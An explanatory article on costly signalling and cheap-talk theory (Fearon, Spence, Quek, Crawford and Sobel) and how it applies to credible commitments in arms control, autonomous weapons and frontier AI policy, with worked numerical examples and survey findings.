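# Costly signals and cheap talk in AI and arms-control policy

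## What are costly signals and cheap talk?

A costly signal is a statement or act that costs a dishonest sender more than it costs an honest one, so it carries information about the sender. Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds no one and gives outsiders nothing to check. Economists and political scientists use the two terms to explain when one party has reason to believe another. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments and companies make many statements about what their systems can do and how they will use them, and their rivals must decide which to believe.

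One government announces that humans will always stay in control of its weapons. Another makes the same announcement and also lets foreign inspectors examine the weapons, their software and the records of their use. A government that secretly planned to let its weapons choose their own targets could make the announcement as easily as an honest one. It would be much more reluctant to admit inspectors, who might discover the plan. A rival therefore learns little from the announcement, but it learns something from the invitation to inspect even before the inspectors arrive.

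In this example, the government is the sender, and the rival that draws conclusions is the receiver. The sender's type is the fact about the sender that the receiver cannot see. Here, it is whether the government means to keep its word.

### Why honest and dishonest senders say the same thing

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement could spare both sides the cost of war. In one example, two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 gives both of them $80. They cannot both be right, and if they pooled what they knew about their armies, they would arrive at a common estimate and could find a bargain that both preferred to fighting.

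In Fearon's account, states can fail to reach a deal that avoids war because their leaders have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Leaders know things about their forces and their willingness to fight that other states do not. They want to avoid war, but they also want a good deal, and a state may get a better one by seeming stronger or more determined than it is. Sometimes a state instead has an incentive to hide its strength so that its adversary does not prepare for it.

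In Fearon's simple model of this, state A decides how much to take from state B without knowing how willing B is to fight. Before A moves, B may announce anything. If A took less whenever B sounded ready to fight, B would sound that way even if it would give way at once, so A would have no reason to listen. Fearon proved that if the announcement itself changes neither side's payoffs, A makes the same demand whatever B says (leaving aside cases in which A picks its demand at random). The risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

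The July crisis of 1914 shows how cheap talk can fail a sender that is telling the truth. On 21 July, a week before the fighting began, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that St. Petersburg would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Jagow, had written on 18 July that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia would have said much the same if it had been bluffing.

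The economist Thomas Schelling had described the honest sender's difficulty decades earlier in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). He asked how a prisoner under torture could persuade his captors that he does not know the secret they want. The prisoner is telling the truth but has no way to make them believe it. Schelling concluded that "talk can be cheap when moves are not", because a move can bring visible costs or risks, or close off later choices, and so provide evidence that speech alone cannot. Words can still inform a receiver whose interests partly match the sender's, or one that will deal with the sender repeatedly.

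### What makes a signal informative

Cost alone does not make a signal credible. The standard demonstration is the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which employers cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Applicants in Group I are worth 1 to the employer and those in Group II are worth 2. Education does not raise anyone's productivity in the example, but an amount *y* of it costs a member of Group I *y* and a member of Group II only *y*/2, counting effort as well as money.

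Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by getting more than 1.5 units or a smaller amount above zero, so each applicant chooses either 1.5 units or none.

| | Pay with no education | Pay minus cost with 1.5 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | No education |
| Group II | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 1.5 units |

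The groups act differently, so the employer can tell them apart, and its belief about education turns out to be correct. This is a separating outcome, and it depends on how much education the employer requires. If the employer requires less than 1 unit, members of Group I would also find education worth getting. If it requires more than 2 units, members of Group II would forgo it. In either case everyone acts alike and the employer learns nothing, which is a pooling outcome. Pooling also follows if education costs both groups the same, because they then face the same choice and decide the same way. Spence called the difference in costs the critical assumption.

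The same test applies to the government that admits inspectors. Inspections expose some military secrets whether or not the host is honest, so that loss doesn't distinguish honest governments from cheating ones. Admitting inspectors signals honesty because a cheating government expects a further loss if they catch it. If the host can steer inspectors away from anything incriminating, that further loss disappears, and the host can lose a great deal from the visit without showing that it is honest.

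Spence's example also shows that signalling can leave honest senders worse off. If the two groups are equally large and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, Group I ends up with 1 and Group II with 1.25, so even the more productive applicants in Group II do worse than when the employer could not tell the groups apart. They study anyway, because once the employer expects education, going without it brings only 1. A state that keeps its promises may likewise be worse off because it has to prove its honesty, which would be unnecessary if other states did not lie.

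### Capability and intention, resolve and reassurance

Some signals concern what the sender can do, and others concern what it intends to do. Capabilities usually leave traces that a rival can look for, but the sender may have good reason to hide its capabilities. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan might have gained concessions by correcting the Russian estimate. But Fearon explains that Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and that Japan would have hurt its chances of winning by revealing how it planned to win.

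Intentions are even harder to verify, since satellites cannot photograph them. Signals about intentions usually express either resolve ("I will fight for this") or reassurance ("I will not attack or exploit you"). Bowen's Boston College dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's attempts at reassurance draws the same distinction between showing resolve in a crisis and showing benign or defensive aims. To be credible, a signal of resolve must be too costly for a state that would back down, and a signal of reassurance must be too costly for a state that plans to attack. Sending troops to a border can show resolve because it creates a risk of war, which a state that would rather back down has more reason to fear. However, Fearon points out that costly signalling can make war more likely.

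Reassurance also faces a commitment problem, which Fearon treats as a separate cause of war. Even when two states understand each other's motives perfectly, one of them may have an incentive to break an agreement later, and more information can't solve this problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's causes to the race for superintelligent AI and argues that the commitment problem is the more serious.

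A single act can also signal both capability and intention. On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at cyberattacks that the company did not plan to release it to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic instead gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare for the danger. A reader could take this as restraint or as an advertisement for a very capable model. Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, called it "fear-based marketing".

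Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models how a warning about danger can also signal progress. In the model, a laboratory can publish proof that it has found a dangerous capability, and a competitor then decides whether to speed up its own research. The proof makes rushing look riskier, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. When dangerous findings are a strong enough sign of progress, the competitor speeds up with some probability even though it fully believes the warning. Advanced laboratories lose the most from being chased, so they stay silent more often. A sensible competitor therefore infers somewhat less progress from a voluntary warning than from a compulsory one. These results are theoretical, and Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

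### Why AI is harder to read

Much of modern AI is dual-use software, meaning the same advance serves civilian and military purposes. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) lists targeting, cyber operations and command and control among its likely military uses. A rival that sees a country investing heavily in AI cannot easily tell whether the purpose is civilian or military. It also cannot always see the systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that models kept secret and run only inside the developer are harder to monitor than those in outside use. States also hide how they use AI in diplomacy, intelligence and security, so "the most consequential deployments are the least visible", according to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026).

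Private companies lead the field, which makes it unclear who the sender is. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms* explains that, apart from rare use of the Defense Production Act, the United States cannot compel companies to work for it and has to attract them. A company's promise therefore does not bind the government, whose own promises may not describe what the company intends. Foreign observers may ignore this distinction, so a company that shows off a product may send a signal its government did not choose to send. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. They consistently connected the company's abilities with the power of the American state.

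AI also changes quickly, and policies change with it. The US Defense Department issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and updated it in 2023. In 2026 a White House memorandum on accelerating military and intelligence uses of AI required the Pentagon to review and update it again within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A foreign government that had relied on the 2023 text would have to start its assessment over. It might also have misread that text. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025) found that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite an American requirement for a "human in the loop" that does not exist.

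### How the idea reached AI policy

Schelling's work on bargaining and nuclear deterrence first brought the study of signals into security policy. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed it further in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which separates signals that a state can send "on the cheap" from what he called indices, evidence that a receiver trusts because the sender could hardly fake it. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes indices as too costly, or too integral to what the actor is, to counterfeit. Spence borrowed the term "index" from Jervis for traits that a job applicant cannot alter, such as age, and thanked Schelling for help with the research.

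In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, the fullest early application of costly signals to AI, through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They asked how policymakers can credibly reveal their own intentions in AI and assess those of others, and argued that public debate had given costly signals too little attention. They worried that, as governments and companies raced to deploy more capable systems, one side might escalate a dispute because it had misread the other. They sorted costly signals into four kinds according to when the sender incurs the cost and whether it can recover it. Their case studies covered military AI, American efforts to promote AI that respects democratic values, and the release of large language models by private companies.

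Imbrie, Daniels and Toner define a costly signal as one for which the sender bears a cost if it backs down or fails to keep its word. Spence's condition is broader and fits their own list better, because that list includes costs that the sender bears from the start, even if it keeps its promise.

The report describes signals as useful but easy to get wrong. Some are unintentional, and companies may weigh the costs differently from governments. Openness can also conflict with privacy and security, so CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* advises policymakers to consider whether to reveal a capability, how, and through which channels. The report recommends rehearsing signals in crisis exercises with allies and competitors. Its evidence is a review of the scholarly literature and the three cases, which can show how a signal might work but not how often rivals believe one. That December, Daniels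 presented the argument to a wider audience in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article about President Biden's executive order on AI. Patell and Guest use the same four kinds of cost to examine how the United States could reassure its adversaries about much more powerful systems.

### Autonomous weapons and frontier AI

Lethal autonomous weapons systems are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, although states dispute the exact definition. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there require consensus, and each delegation has to judge whether the others mean what they say about human control.

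Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies currently develop most of them. These companies publish safety pledges and warnings, which customers, regulators, competitors and foreign governments each have different reasons to believe or doubt.

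## Which kinds of cost make a promise or a threat believable?

A sender can make its word believable by incurring a cost now, or by arranging to incur one later if it breaks its word. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) models both methods. Mobilising troops sinks costs, because the money is gone whatever happens next. A leader who instead makes a public commitment ties their own hands, because voters or other domestic audiences will punish a retreat. The leader incurs this audience cost only by retreating.

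Both models use the same game. Two states dispute an issue, and neither knows how much the other values it. The defender chooses how large a signal to send. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to press its claim. If it does, the defender either fights or gives way. A defender that sinks costs bears the cost of its signal whatever happens, while one that ties its hands bears it only if it gives way.

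### When a sunk cost separates the types

Suppose a government promises to keep human operators in charge of its weapons, and backs the promise with an expensive gesture that it cannot undo. If it means to keep the promise, its rivals' trust is worth 10 to it, because trust opens the way to a lasting agreement. If it plans to cheat, trust is worth only 4, because the benefits end when its rivals find out. The gesture costs *c* in both cases. It separates honest governments from dishonest ones when

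dishonest type's gain from trust < *c* < honest type's gain from trust.

| Cost of the gesture | Honest government (trust worth 10) | Dishonest government (trust worth 4) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 − 6 = 4, makes the gesture | 4 − 6 = −2, does not | Separating |
| 3 | 10 − 3 = 7, makes the gesture | 4 − 3 = 1, makes it too | Pooling |
| 12 | 10 − 12 = −2, does not | 4 − 12 = −8, does not | Pooling |

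At a cost of 3, cheats make the gesture too, so a rival learns nothing from it.

In Spence's example, education brings every applicant the same pay but costs some of them more. Here both governments face the same cost but value trust differently. Either difference can separate the types. But if trust were worth 10 to the cheating government and 4 to the honest one, no single cost would separate them, because the cheating government would accept any cost that the honest one would.

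A signal can reduce the risk of war even when its cost is too low to prevent all bluffing. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), give the example of a crisis in which the defender cannot tell whether a challenger is tough or weak. Victory is worth 10 to the challenger, and the status quo is worth 0. Escalating costs a tough challenger 5. If it costs a weak challenger 11, even a successful bluff results in a net loss of 1, so only tough challengers escalate. If it costs a weak challenger 7, a successful bluff results in a net gain of 3, so weak challengers sometimes escalate too.

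The cost of 7 still makes the defender less likely to resist. If the defender initially thinks the challenger is less than 80% likely to be tough, it resists with probability 3/20, compared with 1/2 when escalation has no cost. Tough challengers fight when they meet resistance, so the risk of war also falls to 30% of what it is when escalation has no cost. Weak challengers do not bluff more often in response, because they bear the cost even when a bluff succeeds.

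### When tied hands hold

A tied-hands commitment works when the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. Suppose a government would gain 4 by secretly letting its weapons choose their own targets. If the penalty is 6, breaking its promise would leave it 2 worse off, so it keeps the promise. If the penalty is only 3, it would gain 1 overall and so breaks the promise. A government that keeps its promise incurs no penalty, however large the penalty is. The chance of detection also matters. If rivals have only an even chance of discovering the breach, a penalty of 6 has an expected value of 3, which is less than the gain of 4, so the government breaks its promise.

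Tying hands can change what a sender will do, as well as reveal what it already intended. Slantchev's weak challenger gets −12 from war and −10 from giving in, so it gives in when the defender resists. A sunk cost of 11 lowers these payoffs to −23 and −21, so the challenger still gives in. If its leader instead publicly promises not to back down, and breaking that promise would carry an audience cost of 6, giving in brings −16 while war still brings −12, so the weak challenger fights. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this difference between making a commitment and sending a signal, which earlier work had often confused.

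The same change of incentives makes tying hands dangerous, because if a challenger presses its claim anyway, the defender may now prefer fighting to backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders still do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

Leaders never bluff in the equilibria of either model, meaning they never send a costly signal and then fail to respond to a challenge. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, and treated this as a puzzle for the theory. The model also implies that a small signal can be worse than none. A defender that fully intends to fight loses nothing by making the strongest commitment available, so a weaker one suggests doubt about whether it will fight.

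### Two questions, four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek observed that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. The sender bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later, but bears the cost of breaking a tied-hands commitment later, and only if it breaks the commitment. Quek treated these two differences separately and found four possible combinations, of which earlier theory had covered only two.

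| | Sender pays whatever it does next | Payment depends on what the sender does next |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Sender pays later | Installment cost | Tied hands |

Installment costs are fixed future payments. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Quek put the total cost of building nuclear storage at existing airbases in Western Europe at $384 million, and estimated that maintaining one such base costs about $260 million a year. The receiver has to rely on its expectations about future payments, and it may discount them because distant costs weigh less than immediate ones and because the sender may stop paying. If stopping is easy, the sender may also need to tie its hands to make the installments believable.

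A reducible cost is one that the sender pays up front and recovers, in part or in full, by doing what it said. A state that buys weapons before a war has already met part of the cost of fighting, and a state that builds shelters will lose fewer civilians if war comes. Both preparations make a threat to fight more believable because they lower the state's remaining cost of fighting, even if they don't improve its chances of winning.

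Quek used this idea to explain why some gestures with little military value seem to matter in crises. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced both the naval blockade of Cuba and the evacuation of American families from the Guantánamo base. Soviet intelligence later reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received that report just before he wrote his 26 October letter proposing a peaceful settlement. He had also learned that American forces were on heightened alert and of a leak suggesting that Washington was about to intervene in Cuba, so the hospital order may have made little difference on its own.

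Suppose each of the four signals costs a sender 6 if it breaks its word. If it keeps its word, a sunk or installment cost is still 6, but tied hands cost nothing and a reducible cost may fall to nothing. Sunk and installment costs are therefore the same for honest and dishonest senders, and separate them only if being trusted is worth more to the honest ones. Tied-hands and reducible costs are higher for dishonest senders.

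If a threat succeeds and the rival backs off, a sender with tied hands pays nothing, according to the appendix to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. A sender that paid a reducible cost loses the money, because it can recover it only by fighting.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Kennedy's blockade risked his reputation and committed the United States to months of expense and risk at sea. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek therefore recommends breaking a signal into its parts and asking which kind of cost each part imposes.

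### How people rated the four signals

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They all read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

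| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three mechanisms, a small cost made the threat no more believable than no cost. Scores fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. A large sunk cost clearly raised credibility (p < 0.001), and a large tied-hands cost raised it less (p = 0.035). Only reducible costs raised credibility at both levels, with a clear increase at each step (p < 0.001).

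Quek concluded that every mechanism can improve credibility when the cost is high, but the evidence for installment costs is weak. The high-cost installment signal was significantly more credible than the low-cost one (p = 0.040), but not significantly more credible than the free one (p = 0.147). Quek suggested that this is because people discount future payments.

The zero-cost column is a reason to be cautious about the ranking. All four groups read about a threat that cost X nothing, yet their average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording probably influenced the answers, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. Reducible costs gained the most partly because their score at zero cost was the lowest, and at the highest cost they scored almost the same as tied hands.

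The experiment also left out much of what matters in a real crisis. Its countries had no names or histories, and Quek told respondents exactly what the signal had cost. Without that information, receivers may miss or misread a signal. Quek simplified the scenario deliberately to isolate the effect of the cost, and cited an earlier study in which elites and the public responded to costly signals in similar ways. All the messages were threats, so the results cannot establish which kind of cost best supports a promise of restraint.

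### The four mechanisms in AI policy

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* gives AI examples for each of Quek's mechanisms. Classifying a measure as "tying hands," for instance, identifies the type of cost it might impose, but the measure still has to meet the conditions that make such a cost informative.

| Mechanism | Examples in *Decoding Intentions* | What the example needs to work as a signal |
|---|---|---|
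| Tying hands | National AI policy statements; votes in multilateral bodies; public commitments to test and evaluate models | Someone who can detect a breach and will punish it |
| Sunk costs | Licensing and registration of algorithms; large investments in testbeds and other test facilities | A burden on the sender itself that a dishonest sender would refuse |
| Installment costs | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting tools for AI chips in data centres | Payments or access that the sender cannot easily stop |
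| Reducible costs | More interpretable AI models; participation in developing AI investment standards; alternative design principles | A return that the sender collects only by keeping its word |

A policy statement does not tie a government's hands if nobody will punish a breach. Any gain then makes the promise worth breaking, and the statement is cheap talk. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States appeared to benefit. Allies or legislators might punish a breach, but only if the statement is precise enough for them to recognise one. A government that can revise its policy whenever it likes may not need to break it, because it can change the policy first.

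Votes in multilateral bodies have a similar weakness. According to Yoder's *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026), a state that wants to change the international order may still find it useful to join the institutions that support it. Building and contributing to institutions is better evidence of shared goals than joining them, because it costs something. A vote for restraint is therefore weak evidence unless it brings obligations or expenses that a hostile government would avoid.

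A company's public commitment to test its models is more binding when it is specific. If the company names the test, the date and the result that would stop a release, outsiders can check whether it kept the commitment. A promise to test "responsibly" gives them almost nothing to check. Even a specific promise binds the company only if customers, regulators or investors would respond to a breach.

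Licensing rules mainly regulate companies, which bear most of the cost of complying. The government whose intentions are in doubt may bear little of it. An aggressive government might also want licences, since they would give it control over who builds the most capable systems. A foreign rival would learn more from licensing if the rules also restricted the government's own military and intelligence agencies in ways that an aggressive government would not accept.

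A US executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary process in which developers submit frontier systems for federal security review before public release. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* describes this as well short of licensing, though it gives Washington another chance to influence releases. A foreign government could see the review as a sign of caution or as a way for US officials to get early access to powerful models.

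Test facilities are also ambiguous signals, because any military wants weapons that work, including one that plans to attack. Much of the spending also buys the state more reliable systems, so under Quek's definition it would often be a reducible cost rather than a sunk one. The state gets this benefit whether or not it uses the systems with restraint.

Sustained verification is the strongest example in the table. Every participant bears installment costs in staff, equipment and lost secrecy, but only a participant that is cheating has to fear what the inspectors will find. Accounting for AI chips could work similarly if outsiders can check the records and notice missing hardware. Either arrangement is less credible if the host can cancel it, although a sudden cancellation would warn rivals.

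The examples of reducible costs are the weakest. Interpretable models, whose internal reasoning people can inspect and understand, help careful and reckless developers alike to find faults, so investing in them is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Agreeing to help develop standards costs little at first, so it fits the category poorly unless it requires money or staff in advance. Alternative design principles look more promising. A state could pay to build human approval so deeply into a weapon that removing it would require an expensive redesign. The state would benefit from that investment if it kept its promise and lose much of its value if it didn't. Rivals would still need a way to confirm the design.

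### Do audiences punish leaders who break their word?

The credibility of public commitments depends heavily on audience costs, and political scientists disagree about whether those costs matter in practice. Fearon set out the theory in a 1994 article, arguing that an adversary should take a leader's public threat of force seriously because backing down would do the leader political damage at home. Fearon expected this damage to be greater for leaders who answer to voters, and democracies therefore to prevail more often in crises.

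In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for this process in crises after 1945, including Suez, the Sino-Indian War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any evidence of it. Leaders usually avoided threats that would commit them unambiguously. The Eisenhower administration, for instance, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which left it free to decide what counted as an answer. A leader who backs down can also claim that the threat did not cover what the opponent did, or present a boycott or a larger defence budget as the promised response.

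Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether the leader was consistent. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public was usually hawkish already and would have disliked a concession even if the leader had made no threat, so its anger at a retreat may have had little to do with the broken threat.

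Snyder and Borghard acknowledge a limitation of historical cases. If audience costs work well, leaders will avoid threats they might have to abandon, and historians will rarely see anyone incur those costs. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning some people to read about a leader who backs down. Many have found that citizens disapprove of a leader who makes a threat and then retreats.

For the threat to work as a signal, the adversary must expect the leader's own people to punish an empty threat. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested that expectation on 1,404 Americans. In its scenario, a foreign leader either threatened to remove an American military base by force or made no threat, and then took no military action. Respondents judged whether the leader's own people would approve. The share expecting approval was 28.6 percentage points lower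 after an empty threat than after no threat.

The type of government made no clear difference. Expected approval fell by 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship. Before respondents learned how the crisis ended, a threat raised the share who thought an attack was likely by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. The findings support the idea that receivers can recognise audience costs, but not that democracies have an advantage in using them. They concern the public's expectations in an imagined crisis, where respondents are told explicitly about the threat and the retreat. Takei and colleagues note that historical evidence suggests Khrushchev did not seriously consider American domestic politics in 1962.

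Promises of peace are harder to support in this way than threats. Hawkish voters may welcome a leader abandoning a concession to an adversary. Some experiments found that Americans punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, but a 2023 replication did not reproduce the effect. Yoder adds that these experiments concerned short crises, in which a state promises restraint over a particular dispute. A state trying to show it is generally peaceful needs an audience that will care about the promise for years.

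Foreign audiences may be more dependable. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. On a four-point scale, that information reduced belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 and in Japan's by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91. The difference between China, a US rival, and Japan, a US ally, was statistically significant.

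A broken promise therefore damaged credibility even when the military build-up was the same. The damage was less consistent on other measures, such as support for the new policy or willingness to work with the government. Because the experiment began after the promise was broken, it did not test whether fear of a bad reputation would have made the country keep its promise, or whether a rival who expected that fear would have believed the promise.

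### Why reassurance usually costs honest senders more

A state that really intends to fight can make a threat at almost no cost. Its leader can promise never to retreat, expecting to keep the promise and so avoid the audience cost. Military preparations cost money, but they also improve the state's position if war comes. A bluffing state benefits much less from them because it plans to back down. Yoder cites research finding that reducible costs like these are far more common in international politics than purely sunk ones.

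An honest promise of peace usually makes the sender more vulnerable. A state that reduces its forces has less protection against the receiver and against other countries. A state that buys only defensive weapons gets less security for its money if offensive ones would protect it more efficiently. Even a leader who makes aggression politically damaging by publicly embracing pacifism may find it harder to respond to a third country's hostility.

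Arms control involves a similar sacrifice. Even a hostile state may sign an agreement that benefits both sides equally, for its own gain. Yoder argues that an agreement has to favour the receiver to credibly signal shared goals, but this leaves the sender more exposed to exploitation. Losing military secrets to inspectors adds to the sacrifice.

These costs can stop honest senders from signaling. Suppose a reassuring gesture costs 6 in lost security, while trust is worth 5 to a peaceful government and 4 to a hostile one. Neither makes the gesture, so the receiver learns nothing from its absence. The peaceful government might offer something that costs only 3, but the hostile one would copy it. A receiver that concludes "they would have done more if they meant it" could be wrong about a state that found the risk too great.

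Changes in power make reassurance even harder. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, because hostility could provoke other states into stopping its rise. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers struggled to interpret China's cooperative behaviour in the early 2000s. Rising power makes threats more believable, because a state that is willing to fight while weak will probably be more willing when it is strong. A country that expects a large advantage from AI will therefore find it harder to make a promise of restraint believable than to make a threat believable.

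Reassurance also takes longer than a crisis, and a later government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promise. Fearon argued that leaders therefore struggle to tie their hands far into the future, which makes sunk costs (those that honest and dishonest governments incur alike) the more practical signal for long-term policy.

The receiver may also be unable to tell which goal explains a state's behaviour. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control of shipping. The United States would have much less reason to worry about the first two than the last two. A state with hostile aims can therefore claim to be acting on whichever motive will alarm the receiver least. When both sides already know that they disagree, a state has more reason to be truthful about what it values most, because it wants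 concessions on that issue.

Yoder bases the comparison on the signals scholars have identified, not on how often each succeeds, and does not claim that reassurance is impossible. The receiver can sometimes make reassurance easier, for example by adopting a limited containment policy that it will maintain however friendly the rising state appears. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, since it will face some opposition either way.

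## When do words that cost nothing carry information?

Words that cost nothing can carry information when a misled receiver would make a mistake that also hurts the sender, because the sender then has a reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that talk does not directly change anyone's payoff, but people respond to it, and their responses do. They trace the common view that such words are worthless to confusion about this point.

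In their example, an employer must give an applicant, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If her ability is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 to her and the demanding one, which she would find too stressful, is worth 0. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 and the undemanding one, which would bore her, is worth 0. The employer can believe what Sally says about her ability, because lying would get her the job she likes less. Unlike Spence's applicants, she does not need to buy education to prove it. But if the demanding job pays so well that it is worth 2 to her even when her ability is low, she will claim high ability in either case, and the employer will learn nothing from her claim.

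### When interests partly match

Most senders and receivers agree on some things and disagree on others. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a number that the receiver does not. They showed that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the number falls in, and that messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

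Suppose a government has tested a new kind of AI system and knows how dangerous it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rival government considers every value equally likely. The rival must decide how cautiously to use similar systems and wants its caution to match the danger. The first government wants the rival's caution to exceed that level by an amount *b*, the bias, because caution also slows the rival down. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rival's choice and the choice that side prefers.

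The first government can't credibly report the exact number. If *b* is 0.1 and the rival believes every figure, the government will add 0.1 to the truth. If the rival subtracts 0.1 to correct for this, the government will add 0.2. Farrell and Rabin explain that talk can still convey information if the rival recognises only a few possible meanings, because even the smallest exaggeration may then be larger than the government wants.

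With a bias of 0.1, the first government can credibly send two messages, "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for a danger above it. The rival responds to each with the midpoint of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true danger is 0.2, the first government would like the rival to choose 0.3. Saying "low" produces a choice 0.15 too small, while "high" produces one 0.35 too large, so the government tells the truth. The cut falls at 0.3 because, at that level of danger, the government would like the rival to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both responses.

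The same reasoning fixes every cut. Suppose a range of length *L*₁ meets a higher range of length *L*₂ at the point *x*. The rival's two responses are *x* − *L*₁/2 and *x* + *L*₂/2, and the point halfway between them is *x* + (*L*₂ − *L*₁)/4. A sender at the cut must be indifferent between the two messages, so this halfway point must equal the choice it prefers, *x* + *b*. Therefore

*L*₂ − *L*₁ = 4*b*,

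and each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *n* messages, the lowest range has length (1 − 2*bn*(*n* − 1))/*n*. Only values of *n* that make this length positive are possible.

| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Cuts | Rival's responses | Rival's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.031 |
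| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | None | 0.5 | 0.083 |

Cheap talk can therefore reduce the rival's average squared error, compared with no communication, by 81% when the bias is 0.05 and by 63% when it is 0.1. The sender also does better on average, since its average loss equals the rival's average squared error plus *b*².

The ranges widen in the direction of the bias. When *b* is 0.05, the lowest range covers about an eighth of the scale and the highest covers more than half. A government that wants to alarm its rival is therefore least informative when the danger is greatest. A developer that wants to play down a danger has the opposite bias, so its admissions of serious danger can be fairly precise. A vague statement may be the most precise one that the receiver could believe, so it is not necessarily evasive.

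Informative talk isn't guaranteed even when it is possible. If the receiver ignores everything the sender says, the sender may as well say anything, which gives the receiver good reason to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling implausible when people share a language and have no reason to lie. Listeners normally start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But when the two sides' interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium is effectively babbling (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Cheap Talk*, 2024).

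### Promises about future actions

The receiver of a promise has to consider whether the sender will still want to keep it when the time comes. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the sender would want to do what it says once the receiver believed it, and self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true.

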